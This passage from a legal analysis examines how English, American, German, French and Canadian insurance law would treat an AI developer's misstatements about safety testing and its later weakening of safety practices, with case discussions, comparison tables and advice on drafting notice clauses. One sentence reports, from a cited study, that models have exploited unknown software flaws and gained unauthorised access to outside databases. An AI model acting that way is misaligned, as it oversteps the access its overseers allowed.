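American courts usually either enforce the policy in full or let the insurer rescind it. They rarely reduce a claim in proportion to the premium. In April 2026 the Michigan Supreme Court upheld Progressive's rescission of a car insurance policy held by Janice Sherman, who had misstated where she kept her vehicles and whom she lived with. The correct answers would have raised her premium by 83 percent, according to Insurance Journal's *Michigan Court Sides With Progressive in Policy Misrepresentation Case* (2026). Progressive refunded about $1,500 and paid nothing for her injuries. Under the English formula, it would have paid about 55 percent of the claim.

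The American Law Institute, an association of judges, professors and practising lawyers, once considered a rule more generous to policyholders than the English one. *Insurance Law Between Commercial Law and Consumer Law* (He and Chen, 2021) describes a 2013 draft that allowed rescission only for intentional or reckless misstatements. For other misstatements, the insurer would have paid the claim minus the missing premium, so the developer in the worked example would have received $48 million.

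The Institute dropped this proposal when it turned the draft into a Restatement, because a Restatement is meant to summarise existing case law and the cases didn't support the proposal. Critics had also objected that the missing premium could be hard to estimate, and that policyholders are better placed than insurers to prevent mistakes about their own affairs. He and Chen would prefer to let courts choose the remedy based on how serious the misstatement was, how far the policyholder was to blame and whether the misstatement was related to the loss.

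The final Restatement of the Law of Liability Insurance (2018) doesn't bind any court but is a useful guide to the usual American approach. Sections 7 to 9, which Chandler reprints in *Insurance Regulation*, let an insurer rescind a policy over an innocent misstatement if it was material and the insurer reasonably relied on it. The insurer has to prove both. It must also return the premium, even to a policyholder that lied.

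Under section 8, a misstatement is material only if a reasonable insurer in this insurer's position would have refused the policy or offered substantially different terms. If an applicant says she drives two miles to work when she drives five, and she should have paid $1,025 instead of $1,000, she keeps her cover. A difference of $2 million on a $3 million premium would very likely be substantial.

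Under Section 9, which covers reliance, the insurer must show that it would itself have refused the policy or offered substantially different terms, and that its failure to discover the truth was reasonable. It doesn't have to show that the misstatement had anything to do with the loss. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a father halves his premium by saying that he will be the main driver of a car that his teenage daughter will mostly drive. When he later has an accident while driving it himself, the insurer can still refuse to pay.

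Some states require a connection with the loss, but the Restatement rejects this requirement, partly because the connection can be too hard to prove. Proving it would be especially hard with AI, because the insurer would have to show that running the test would have revealed the flaw, and that the developer would then have fixed the flaw or held back the model.

### How four states treat a misstatement

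Under section 3105 of New York's Insurance Law, *Representations by the insured*, a misstatement is material only if the truth would have led the insurer to refuse "to make such contract". An insurer that charged $3 million, but would have charged $5 million had it known the truth, could argue that it would have refused the contract at the lower price. The policyholder's good faith is no defence. *Even an Innocent Material Mistake on an Insurance Application* (New York Appellate Digest, 2017) describes an owner who lost cover after calling a three-family house a two-family one.

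However, New York insurers do need evidence that an error was material. In *Alexi Home Design v Union Mutual* (2024), an insurer tried to rescind because the application gave the wrong number of apartments in a Bronx building. An appeals court refused to rule for the insurer without a trial because the insurer had not proved that the error was material, as the law firm Pasich reports in *First Department Rebuffs Common Insurer Premium, Rescission Claims* (2024). The same court did let an insurer rescind an engineer's commercial liability policy over false answers in his application, according to Sellers in *Associated Industries voids liability policy over engineer's false application*.

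California also allows rescission for an honest mistake. In *Mitchell v. United National Insurance* (2005), the Court of Appeal held that negligent and unintentional misstatements were enough for rescission, even though the policy had a clause about wilful misrepresentation. Insurers can also prove materiality more easily in California. Alexi, a legal research service, quotes a Californian decision under which an insurer's having asked a specific question is usually enough to prove it. A developer that falsely answers "How many models did you release without a full test?" would struggle to argue that the number was unimportant.

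The *California Insurance Code* protects an applicant that passes on someone else's information, believes it and explains where it came from, unless it came from an agent whose duty was to provide it. A developer could probably rely on this protection when repeating an outside laboratory's results, but not when repeating what its own head of testing reported for the application.

Section 154 of the Illinois Insurance Code, *Misrepresentations and false warranties*, lets an insurer rescind if the applicant intended to deceive it, or if the misstatement materially affected either the insurer's acceptance of the risk or the hazard it took on. The misstatement must also appear in the policy, an attachment to it or the written application. An oral claim about testing at a meeting with underwriters would not be enough, nor would a safety framework published only on the developer's website. In California,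 however, a representation can be oral. The Illinois statute also prevents insurers from rescinding certain classes of policy after one year or one policy term, whichever is shorter.

A higher premium may not satisfy the Illinois test by itself. In *Direct Auto v Koziol*, a driver's application omitted a second car that would have raised his premium by 35 percent. According to the law firm Traub Lieberman, the appeals court held that the higher premium didn't prove the omission was material, because the insurer had no evidence that its actual risk was greater. The insurer in the worked example could show that the premium should have been two-thirds higher, but it might also have to show that skipping the October test made a loss more likely or more severe.

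Texas is the hardest of the four states for insurers. In *American National Insurance Company v. Bertha Arce* (2023), a man applied for $25,000 of life insurance. An agent read out the questions and recorded an incorrect "no" to one about diseases of the stomach, liver and other organs. The applicant died in a car accident thirteen days after the insurer issued the policy, and the insurer refused to pay his mother.

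In Arce, a life insurance case, the Texas Supreme Court held that the insurer had to prove that the applicant intended to deceive it. Justice Devine wrote that insurers must prove this for "any type of insurance", and must also prove that the applicant made a false, material statement and that they relied on it. Phelps Dunbar's *Texas Supreme Court Holds Insurers Must Show "Intent to Deceive"* describes an earlier Texas decision that imposed the same intent requirement on an insurer of doctors' liability. The law firm expects that Texas insurers will rarely win without a trial, since a jury usually decides intent.

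The table applies these rules to the worked example. It assumes that the insurer can prove materiality and reliance, and that it would have charged $5 million for the same cover. In the American rows, an insurer that pays nothing would normally return the premium.

| Law | Innocent misstatement | Careless misstatement | Knowing misstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | $30 million | $30 million | Nothing, and the insurer keeps the premium |
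| New York | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| California | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Illinois | Nothing, if the insurer proves a material effect on the risk | Nothing, if the insurer proves a material effect on the risk | Nothing |
| Texas | $50 million | $50 million | Nothing, if the developer meant to deceive |
| Restatement | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

### Travelers and the missing authentication

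The closest American parallel to a false statement about AI testing is a dispute about cyber security between the insurer Travelers and International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. In December 2020, hackers used an administrator's username and password to attack ICS with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. When ICS applied to Travelers for cyber insurance in 2022, it disclosed the attack and said it had improved its security.

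Travelers asked whether ICS required multi-factor authentication for administrators, meaning a password plus something else, such as a code sent to a phone. ICS answered yes. Its president, Dennis Espinoza, signed the application and a separate attestation that ICS required multi-factor authentication for all administrators' access to its servers. Travelers issued a policy with $1 million of cover, starting on 4 April 2022.

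In May, ICS suffered another ransomware attack. Travelers investigated and concluded that ICS used multi-factor authentication only for its firewall. On 6 July, Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the policy and declare that it owed nothing for the attack or any other claim. It alleged that it would never have issued the policy if it had known the truth, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022).

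Seven weeks later, on 26 August, ICS joined Travelers in asking the court to declare the policy void from its first day, according to Insurance Journal. They agreed that it would cover nobody for past, present or future claims, and that each side would pay its own legal costs. The court entered judgment for Travelers based on this agreement, so no judge decided whether ICS's answers were false or what Travelers would have done if it had known the truth.

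*Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*, by the law firm Taft, sets out arguments that ICS never tested in court. The question on the application didn't mention servers, so a jury might have found that "yes" was a fair answer for a company that protected its firewall. The attestation mentioned servers, but not what kind of authentication they needed. An administrator who needed a password to log in and a badge to enter the server room would arguably have used two factors.

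Taft's strongest point is that both documents asked the signatory to certify the answers to the best of their knowledge and belief. In *Golden Rule v Schwartz* (2003), the Illinois Supreme Court held that an insurer that uses such wording must judge the answers by what the applicant actually knew and believed. Travelers might therefore have had to prove that ICS knew its answers were false, which the Illinois statute doesn't normally require. Many application forms use this wording, so it could bring Illinois law close to the Texas rule.

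AI developers could easily make a similar mistake. A developer might run its full test on its largest model but not on a smaller model trained from it, or test a model before release but not after a major update. If its chief executive then signs a statement that the company tests "all models", the developer would be in much the same position as ICS, with a real safeguard that covers less than the statement claimed.

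Insurers may also rely on a policy exclusion to refuse a particular claim without rescinding the policy. In an earlier dispute, Columbia Casualty tried to avoid paying Cottage Health, a hospital operator, for a data breach. It alleged that Cottage Health had given false answers in a "Risk Control Self Assessment". It also relied on an exclusion for losses caused by failure to keep up the security measures described in the application, as Inside Privacy's *Cyber Insurer Seeks to Void Data Breach Coverage* explains.

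No American court appears to have decided in 2025 or 2026 whether a false statement about cyber security or AI justified rescinding a policy. The recent rescission decisions concern more ordinary insurance applications, but several address defences that an AI developer might raise.

### Defences for the developer

An insurer can lose even when the policy contains an express promise, if the promise is ambiguous. In *Vlastos v Sumitomo* (1983), which Chandler also reprints, a policy on a building stated: "Warranted that the 3rd floor is occupied as Janitor's residence." After a fire destroyed the building, the insurers alleged that a massage parlour had used part of the floor. A federal appeals court held that the owner might reasonably have understood the sentence to mean only that a janitor lived somewhere on that floor, so it read the sentence in her favour and cancelled the judgment against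 her.

The court considered why an insurer might want a sentence about a resident janitor in the policy, and a resident janitor reduces the risk of fire even if other people use the same floor. A developer could argue similarly about the statement "an independent team tests each model". If the purpose was to have someone check for dangerous capabilities without pressure from the product team, an internal team with its own management might be enough. If the insurer wanted testers from outside the company, it should have asked for them.

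A developer may also argue that the insurer should have noticed the problem. Under the Restatement, an insurer that sees something suspicious must make a reasonable investigation. In one illustration, a driver with five speeding tickets says she has none. The insurer doesn't check her driving record, although it knows her previous insurer cancelled her policy for misrepresentation. Its reliance on her answer is unreasonable, even though she lied. An underwriter's reliance might also be unreasonable if they read that every release passes a full test but have a published report on the October model with an empty section for test results.

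This argument has limits. In *Mt. Vernon v Kelemen* (2025), a federal court in California let an insurer rescind liability policies over false answers, even though the policyholder's predecessor had given the insurer's parent company the correct information three years earlier (Reyes, *No Second Bite at the Apple*). So a developer can't safely assume that one company in an insurance group knows what the developer told another.

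Estoppel prevents an insurer from going back on an assurance that the policyholder reasonably relied on. Suppose the developer tells the insurer's agent about October, and the agent replies that the insurer isn't interested in a single release and the form can stay as it is. Under the Restatement, the insurer is normally treated as knowing what its agent knows, so it can't claim that the false answer misled it. If the agent also assured the developer that the insurer wouldn't rely on the answer, estoppel may prevent the insurer from using it. But brokers often act for the policyholder, so telling the developer's own broker might not count as telling the insurer.

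Under the rules on waiver and delay, an insurer that keeps treating a policy as valid after it learns the truth generally can't rescind it later. If the insurer learned in June what had happened in October but kept collecting premiums without objecting, the developer would have a good argument in August that the insurer had chosen to continue the policy, which English lawyers call affirmation. Insurers try to avoid this by writing to reserve their rights as soon as they suspect a misstatement.

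Texas sets a fixed deadline. Under section 705.005 of the Texas *Insurance Code*, an insurer can use a misstatement as a defence only if, before the 91st day after discovering the falsity, it gives notice that it refuses to be bound by the policy. An insurer that found the gap in the test log on 1 September would have until 30 November. The law does not specify how certain the insurer must be to have "discovered" the falsity, so the two sides might well disagree about whether finding an incomplete log was enough.

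Elsewhere the timing depends more on the circumstances. In 2019 Call One asked its insurer, Berkley, to pay to defend and settle a lawsuit. Berkley first tried to have Call One's coverage claim dismissed under the policy's terms, and only later sought rescission over misstatements in a renewal application. Call One argued that Berkley had given up the right to rescind by not raising it at once. In 2025 a federal court in Illinois disagreed and allowed the rescission, according to Simpson Thacher's *Insurer Entitled to Rescission of Policy Based on Material Misrepresentations* (2025). The court reasoned that the complaint Berkley had tried to get dismissed did not contain the facts relevant to rescission.

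A developer's simplest defence against rescission is that its statement was true. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York found no misrepresentation in an application for policies covering a property owner and manager, and so refused to let the insurer rescind them, as Mealey's reported in *Insurer's Rescission Bid Denied In Coverage Dispute As To Underlying Litigation* (2026). Good test logs could help an AI developer prove quickly that its statement was true, which would be harder if it couldn't find them. The insurer would still have to prove that the statement was false.

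### Proving what an AI insurer would have charged

Except where the insurer has to show intent to deceive, the dispute will often be about what the underwriter would have done if they had known what happened in October. After an $80 million loss, the insurer has an obvious reason to say it would have refused the risk, and the developer has as much reason to say the premium would have stayed the same.

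In an established market, a court can compare the insurer's account with how it treats similar businesses. New York's statute expressly allows this evidence, and the Restatement suggests looking at underwriting manuals, written guidelines and the files of comparable policyholders. An insurer that covers 10,000 restaurants can show what it charges those without sprinklers. But an insurer that covers three AI developers may have no other client that skipped a test, and its guidelines may be only a few months old.

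Insurers haven't settled which policies should cover AI losses. In September 2026, AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM described four ways AI might cause a loss, including a faulty output that harms someone else and a breakdown at a major AI provider. Hinton (2026) points out in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* that they didn't say publicly which part of a company's insurance would pay for each. Without agreement on this, a court would find it hard to identify a normal price.

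The Restatement makes some allowance for new kinds of underwriting. Its test is what a reasonable insurer in the same position would have done, because a test based on the average insurer would make it impossible to insist on honest answers to unusual questions. In one illustration, an insurer finds through research that people who often play a certain video game have more serious car accidents, and it can rescind a policy when an applicant lies about playing. In another, an insurer charges homeowners who have had a sexually transmitted disease 50 percent more because a senior executive believes they are riskier. The insurer has no evidence for this, so a false answer isn't material.

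An insurer that asks about dangerous-capability tests falls between these two. It has good reason to think testing reduces risk, but very little claims data to show by how much. It could call an expert to explain which flaws the tests tend to catch, or use records of incidents at other developers. A court would probably accept that a skipped test was important, but it would be much harder to persuade it that the omission was worth exactly $2 million.

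In England, that figure determines the payment. In the worked example, the insurer owes $37.5 million if the premium should have been $4 million, $25 million if it should have been $6 million, and $15 million if it should have been $10 million. It owes nothing if it would have refused the risk. Experienced underwriters could honestly disagree over most of this range. In an American state that allows rescission for innocent misstatements, the exact figure matters less, because the insurer only has to show that the difference was large enough.

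Davey, in *Proportionality, Fair Presentation of the Risk and the Hypothetical Bargain*, criticises the English approach because judges must imagine the contract the parties would have made, often with too little information. The insurer has the burden of proof, but it also has most of the evidence. Clyde & Co thinks that policyholders will find it hard to disprove an underwriter's account of what he or she would have done, and that the outcome will depend on whether the judge believes the underwriter.

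The developer might argue that if it had discovered the missed October test while preparing its application, it could have run the test in November, before the policy began. If the model had passed, the insurer might have charged the original $3 million. The insurer could reply that a company that misses one test may miss others, so it would have charged more for the weak procedures. Running the test now would help to settle whether the model would have passed, as long as the developer still has the October version.

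A developer with several layers of insurance could have this dispute with each insurer, and the same misstatement could lead to different payments, because each insurer has to prove what it would have done had it known the truth. One might show that it would have refused the risk, another that it would have charged more, and a third might admit that it followed the first insurer's price.

Insurers can make the question easier by recording their reasoning when they set the price. An underwriter might note in December that the quote assumes every release was tested, and that one untested release would add $2 million to the price. A judge is more likely to believe that note than a figure the underwriter first mentions after an $80 million loss.

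## Must the developer report a weakening of its safety practices during the policy?

In England and most American states, a developer that weakens its safety practices during the policy doesn't have to tell its insurer unless the policy requires it. German and French statutes require policyholders to report increased risk, and Canadian statutes do the same for some kinds of insurance. In the worked example, the developer weakened its framework in May and the $80 million claim arrived in August. If its policy is English or American and has no clause about such changes, the insurer can't pay less because of the May decision.

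### The default after the contract is made

The English duty of fair presentation ends when the parties make the contract. From then on, the insurer carries the risk that things get worse, including that the policyholder becomes less careful. Liability insurance would otherwise be worth little, since a business often owes compensation because it was careless. In *The effect of subsequent increases of risk on contracts of insurance*, Smith says it is well established that a later increase in risk does not change the insurer's obligations. Some lawyers see a limited exception for drastic changes. Smith thinks this isn't really an exception, because an insurer can rely on a later change only if the contract, properly read, allows it to.

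American law generally reaches the same result, since a change in May doesn't make a December answer false.

The English duty applies again at renewal and when the parties vary the policy. For a variation, the developer only has to disclose changes in the risk that are relevant to that variation. If it asks in June to add a new product that will go through the weakened tests, the May revision is probably relevant.

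Claims-made policies often also require the policyholder to report circumstances that may lead to a claim. A model's leak of a customer's records would normally qualify, but a shorter test schedule that hasn't yet hurt anyone normally wouldn't.

### How English courts read clauses about increased risk

Insurers can write a reporting duty into the policy, but English courts have read such clauses narrowly. In *Kausar v Eagle Star* (1996), a tenant threatened to damage the policyholder's property soon after the policy's renewal, and a shop window was then broken. The policy required the policyholder to report any change that increased the risk of damage, and withdrew cover until the insurer accepted the increased risk in writing.

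The Court of Appeal held that the clause didn't apply. Lord Justice Saville reasoned that an insurer accepts the chance of a loss in exchange for the premium, so the clause doesn't apply just because a loss has become more likely. It applies only if the situation has become one the insurer never agreed to cover. Lord Justice Staughton pointed out that on a literal reading, a hurricane forecast would end all cover. According to Mondaq's *Increase in Risk Clauses*, commentators thought the decision harsh because it left the clause with no effect.

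The insurer won in *Ansari v New India Assurance* (2009). A landlord had said on the proposal form that an automatic sprinkler system protected his building. By the time of a fire in September 2005, someone had turned the system off indefinitely. The policy ended cover on any "material change in the facts stated in the Proposal Form" unless the insurer agreed in writing to continue it.

The landlord lost, but the Court of Appeal gave "material" a much narrower meaning than it has for disclosure before the contract. Estates Gazette's *Ansari v New India Assurance Ltd* reports that the broader meaning would have ended the policy whenever anything happened that might influence a prudent insurer, even if the insurer would have kept the same terms. The court therefore required a change that took the risk outside what both parties could reasonably have contemplated. Turning the sprinklers off indefinitely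 met that test, but a short shutdown for repairs would not have.

Pinsent Masons' *Ansari v New India Assurance Limited* describes the court's comparison of a sprinkler system with a burglar alarm. A sprinkler system is always meant to be ready, so a statement that it protects the building describes a continuing state. Someone has to switch on an alarm, so stating that a building has one isn't a promise that anyone will. An AI developer's automated filter, which blocks requests for help with biological weapons, resembles the sprinklers. A red team is more like the alarm, since telling the insurer that the company has one isn't a promise that the team will examine every release.

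Small differences in policy wording can matter. In *Forrest v CGU*, a pet food manufacturer went back to using a defective oven in its main building instead of a fryer in an annexe. The policy referred to an alteration that increased the "risk of loss", and the judge let the insurer rely on that clause because a fire in the main building would do more damage. He didn't mention *Kausar*, so it is hard to tell how far the decision extends. The change was more extreme in *Swiss Re v United India*, where work stopped on an insured construction site. According to Mondaq's *Material Alteration to the Insured Risk*, the policy ended automatically because the site had effectively become a warehouse.

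The case with facts closest to a developer cutting corners on safety is *Scottish Coal Company Ltd & Ors v Royal and Sun Alliance Insurance* (2008). In early 2000, the last underground coal mine in Scotland was running short of accessible coal, and its operator decided to mine a leftover pillar with a tunnel through the middle. The tunnel was almost twice as high as the seam, so its roof might collapse as the cutting machine approached. Consultants recommended supports packed with foam. The operator replied that it had no time for the foam, drew up its own design, and then built supports that fell short even of that design. The roof collapsed in May. The operator claimed £2.36 million for property damage and £4.25 million for business interruption.

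The policy would end if there was any "material change in the original risk" that the insurers hadn't agreed to. The High Court judge held that mining through the tunnel may well have increased the risk but did not change it. The policy covered damage from roof falls, and a roof fall caused this damage. The insurers also argued that a clause about inspections required the mine to keep them informed throughout the year. The judge called that a "startling extension" of the duty, which would need the clearest language.

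A clause requiring reasonable steps to prevent accidents didn't help the insurers either. They had to show that the managers recognised the danger and didn't care whether they averted it, but the managers had misunderstood the engineering. A developer that drops a test because it honestly thinks the test is useless would have the same defence, but one whose executives believe a warning that the model is dangerous and release it anyway might not.

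The insurers had given provisional notice that they would cancel the policy on 1 April, pending an inspection. Both sides accepted that the mine had to disclose its changed plans before the insurers decided whether to cancel. The judge found that nobody told the insurers' engineer about the tunnel when he visited in March. The insurers' defence based on this non-disclosure still failed, because they extended the policy at a higher premium after they learned about the tunnel.

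### Increase-of-hazard clauses in American policies

American fire policies have a more direct clause, under which the insurer isn't liable for a loss during a period of increased hazard if the cause of the increase was "within the control or knowledge of the insured". The New York Court of Appeals considered this clause in *Grady v. Concordia Fire Insurance* (1935). New York prescribes the wording of fire policies by statute, with some exceptions, in *Fire insurance contracts; standard policy provisions; permissible variations* (2015). PropertyCasualty360's *Standard Fire Insurance Policy* (2012) lists Nebraska, North Dakota and West Virginia among the states that use New York's 1943 form.

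Either control or knowledge is enough to meet the clause's condition. In *Coffaro v. Queen Insurance Co. of America*, which Midpage reproduces, someone had installed stills in a building and stored large quantities of alcohol there. The jury found that this increased the hazard, but that the policyholder neither knew about it nor controlled it, so the condition was not met. The equivalent at a developer would be a contractor secretly disabling a filter, whereas an executive's decision to disable it would clearly be within the company's control.

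The jury ordinarily decides whether the hazard increased. American courts have generally looked for a substantial change of some duration, so a brief or casual departure from normal use doesn't count. Disabling a filter for an hour to fix a fault probably doesn't increase the hazard in this sense, but deciding to leave it off until the next release probably does.

The clause suspends cover only while the hazard is higher, so cover returns if the owner removes the danger. Older fire policies often made the whole insurance void instead. Suspension is hard to transfer to a claims-made policy because an AI claim may involve several dates, whereas a fire happens at one time. Suppose the developer disables a filter in May and restores it in July, the harm occurs in June, and the claim arrives in August. The clause would have to specify that cover depends on the date of the harm, or the developer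 could argue that cover had returned by the time of the claim.

These clauses belong mainly to property insurance. The standard American general liability form and most D&O policies don't have them. D&O policies usually deal with particular corporate events instead, such as a takeover, after which they typically stop covering later conduct. Some cyber policies exclude losses caused by a failure to maintain stated security measures, as the policy in the Cottage Health dispute did. A condition about material changes to the business as a whole is more common in English policies that combine property and liability cover.

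Many general liability insurers charge for growth by basing the premium on the policyholder's sales and adjusting it after an audit at the end of the year. This works fairly well for a bakery that sells twice as many cakes. But an AI developer's sales may barely change in a month when its new model becomes much better at hacking, so the adjustment may miss the added risk.

### Statutory duties to report increased risk

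Several countries put the duty in legislation, and the table shows the main rules. The Principles of European Insurance Contract Law, a model law written by European academics, apply only if the parties adopt them and their national law permits it.

| Rules | What triggers the duty | Deadline | If the policyholder doesn't report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian statutory condition on material change | A change that is material to the risk and within the policyholder's control and knowledge | Promptly, in writing | The contract is void for the part affected |
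| German Insurance Contract Act, sections 23 to 27 | An increase in the hazard; the policyholder needs consent for one it makes itself | Without undue delay | Anything from full payment to nothing, depending on fault and causation |
| French Insurance Code | New circumstances that increase the risk, or create a new one, and make an earlier answer wrong | 15 days after learning of them | The contract is void for bad faith; otherwise the insurer pays a proportionate share |
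| Principles of European Insurance Contract Law | A material increase of a kind that the policy specifies, if the policy requires notice | A reasonable period set by the policy | The insurer still pays unless the increase caused the loss |

In Canada, the duty to report a change in risk varies by province. Ontario makes it a condition of fire policies, while British Columbia and Alberta apply a similar condition to most general insurance, including liability. The change must be within both the policyholder's control and its knowledge, whereas the New York fire policy requires only one of the two. Once notified, the insurer can cancel the policy or ask for more premium, which the policyholder must pay within 15 days to keep its cover. A policyholder that doesn't report the change loses cover for the "part affected", which is easy to identify when the change concerns one warehouse out of three.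 If a developer removes a filter from one model, the part affected might be claims about that model, but if it weakens its tests for all models without telling the insurer, it could lose most of its cover.

German law initially appears the strictest. A policyholder may not increase the hazard, or let anyone else do so, without the insurer's consent. If the increase comes from outside, such as when hackers publish a new way around a model's safeguards, the policyholder must report it after finding out. An insurer that learns of an increase can charge more, exclude the higher risk or, in some circumstances, terminate the policy, but it generally has only a month to act.

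After a loss, a German insurer owes nothing if the policyholder deliberately increased the hazard without the insurer's consent. If the policyholder was grossly negligent, the insurer reduces the payment according to the degree of fault, and for ordinary negligence it pays in full. It also pays in full if the increase had no effect on the loss. So if the developer removed protections against biological weapons in May and the August claim is for defamation, the removal does not reduce the payment.

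The German rules are less useful to an AI insurer than they look, partly because parties to large commercial policies can agree on different terms. Standard German liability terms also extend cover to increases in the risks that the policy describes, with some exceptions, such as for vehicles that need compulsory insurance. A developer that buys on those terms may have much the same protection as an English developer.

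The French rule depends on what the insurer asked. If the application asked whether the developer tests every release, and the developer stopped doing so on 10 May, its answer is now wrong and the developer has until 25 May to report the change. If the insurer never asked about testing, the developer doesn't have to report it. French insurers who find out after a loss and can't prove bad faith reduce the payment using the same ratio of premiums that English insurers use for innocent misstatements. An insurer that learns of the change and keeps collecting premiums can lose the right to object.

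Under the European Principles, a clause requiring the developer to report "any change that increases risk" would have no effect, because the policy must specify the kind of change. If an unreported change caused the loss, the insurer pays nothing if it would have refused the increased risk, and a proportionate amount if it would have accepted the risk at a higher premium.

### Three changes at an AI developer

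None of these rules was written with AI in mind, and courts haven't applied them to it. The easiest change to classify is the removal of a working safeguard. Suppose a developer permanently switches off its filter for biological weapons because of complaints about refused requests. If the application described the filter, the insurer has a good argument under a clause like the one in *Ansari*. But the developer may have several other protections, such as training the model to refuse and monitoring accounts, and losing one protection out of five is less like leaving a building without sprinklers. German law would probably treat the removal as an increase in the hazard unless the others made the filter redundant.

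A rewritten framework is harder to assess, because a developer can change the document without changing its practice. It might replace "we will test every model" with "we will test models that we judge significantly more capable" and go on testing every model. The revision is evidence that the hazard may increase later, but it isn't an increase in itself, and the insurer would need test logs to prove that one followed. A developer can also stop testing without revising its framework, and the insurer couldn't detect that by reading the document.

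The most difficult case is when the developer moves to a more capable model but keeps the same safeguards. It hasn't removed any protection, but if a filter fails once in 10,000 attempts, each failure can now cause more harm. Whether the insurer accepted this added risk depends on what it agreed to insure.

The developer can argue that its insurer knows the business consists of building better models, and that several releases in a policy year are normal. *Scottish Coal* supports this argument, because the insurer there had agreed to cover roof falls and couldn't limit that cover to the mining methods it expected. Germany's section 27 helps the developer even more, because the rules on increased hazard don't apply where the circumstances show that the parties meant to insure the increase.

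If the developer attached a framework promising stronger protections above a stated level of danger, the insurer can answer that it accepted and priced growth in capability on the understanding that those protections would accompany it. A model that passes that level without them is a different risk from the one both sides contemplated. A general rule seems wrong to me here, and a court would probably start with the documents.

 

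The size of the change also matters. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), models have now been documented exploiting previously unknown software flaws and gaining unauthorised access to outside databases, dangers that were once hypothetical. An insurer that renews in January 2027 can hardly claim that it never contemplated a model with those abilities. It would have a better case if a developer of text models began to sell robots, a change closer to that of the construction site that became a warehouse.

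### What an insurer can learn in public

Developers revise their frameworks often, and usually in public. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers that its Preparedness Framework tracks. It also added a provision letting it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. An insurer that sold cover after that date could have read the provision, so it would struggle to argue that no one had contemplated a later adjustment.

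In February 2026 Anthropic issued version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It dropped an earlier commitment to hold back training unless adequate protections were in place, but promised regular public reports on risk. An underwriter might charge more because of the dropped commitment and less because of the reports. Neither change proves that the company's models became more likely to cause a loss.

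California now requires large AI developers to publish material changes to their safety frameworks. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. *SB 53* (2025) requires these developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

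DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define "material modification". Classifying a change as material wouldn't settle an insurance dispute either, because a change could be material enough to publish and still fall far short of the fundamental change that *Ansari* requires. But the developer's justification for the change could be useful evidence. If the developer writes that it dropped a test to keep pace with competitors, it will find it harder to tell its insurer that the test was worthless.

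The law also leaves gaps for an insurer. It concerns catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. A developer that weakens its protections for users who talk about suicide may therefore have nothing to publish under these provisions. Developers can also redact trade secrets and security details, although they must describe the redactions and keep the full text for five years. An insurer could ask for that text as a condition of cover. Developers must report serious incidents to a state office within 15 days, but these reports are exempt from public records requests.

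SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own frameworks. The ban isn't limited to public statements, so it arguably covers an insurance application. California's attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties, but statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. A developer could avoid a penalty for an honest mistake and still lose its policy, because California lets insurers rescind a policy over innocent misstatements.

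New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), as introduced in the State Senate, has the same 30-day rule and ban on false statements, and gives developers 72 hours to report serious incidents. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the fines at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and reports that a similar Illinois law starts in 2027. In November, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). IRMI notes that private parties can't sue under the Act, so an insurer can use what a developer publishes but can't enforce the duty to publish.

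These state laws may change. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, lists SB 53 as current law but notes that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI legislation. California may also tighten its rules, since Governor Newsom ordered recommendations in September on mandatory independent checks and wider incident reporting. An insurer that wants to hear about changes to the developer's safety practices for a full policy year would be safer putting a reporting duty in the contract than relying on either state's law.

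### Writing a notice clause

A workable clause would list events that both sides can recognise, such as releasing a model without a test that the framework required when the policy began, switching off a named safeguard for more than seven days, publishing a material modification under SB 53, or finding that a model has reached a danger level defined in the framework. The last event covers growing capability directly, so the parties need not argue later about what they contemplated. If the clause instead covered "any material change in AI risk", an English court might well read it as narrowly as in *Kausar*.

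The clause should also state who must receive the notice. In *Scottish Coal*, the parties spent years disputing what the mine had told an engineer during one visit. Written notice to a named underwriter and the broker would avoid such a dispute. If several insurers share the risk, the policy could let the lead insurer accept a change on behalf of the rest. The clause should also state whether a post on the developer's website counts as notice, because otherwise the developer will argue that the insurer could have read it.

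Ten working days is probably long enough to report most events, and is shorter than the 30 days that SB 53 allows for publication. The period has to start when a specified person learns of the event. If it starts when any employee knows, the developer may miss the deadline before its managers hear about the event. If it starts only when the chief executive knows, staff have a reason not to tell the chief executive. The head of safety and the person responsible for insurance would be sensible choices.

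The hardest part of the clause to negotiate is what happens to cover when the developer weakens its practices. If the policy ended automatically, a court might look for ways to avoid such a severe result, and developers might put off useful revisions for fear of losing cover. The clause could instead keep cover in force for 30 days after notice while the insurer proposes a higher premium or an exclusion. The insurer could also cancel, if the policy allows it. If the developer fails to give notice, the clause could let the insurer reduce payment only for losses that the change helped to cause, based on the premium it would have charged had it known. In a claims-made policy, the clause must also specify whether it applies according to the date of the release, the harm or the claim.

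Under such a clause, the developer in the worked example would have written to its insurer in May. If the insurer had then asked for another $600,000 for the rest of the year and the developer had paid it, the weakened framework would give the insurer no reason to reduce the August claim. The insurer could still object to the false statement about October.

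## When may the insurer cancel early, and what more can it do at renewal?

Many American states stop an insurer from cancelling a business's policy partway through the year just because it has changed its mind about the risk. In New York, an insurer that hears about the weakened framework in May can cancel only if the change makes a loss much more likely or more severe. It can refuse to renew the policy in January for almost any lawful reason if it gives enough notice. But these rules usually don't cover policies from insurers without a licence in the state, and AI developers probably buy many of those.

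### Why states restrict early cancellation

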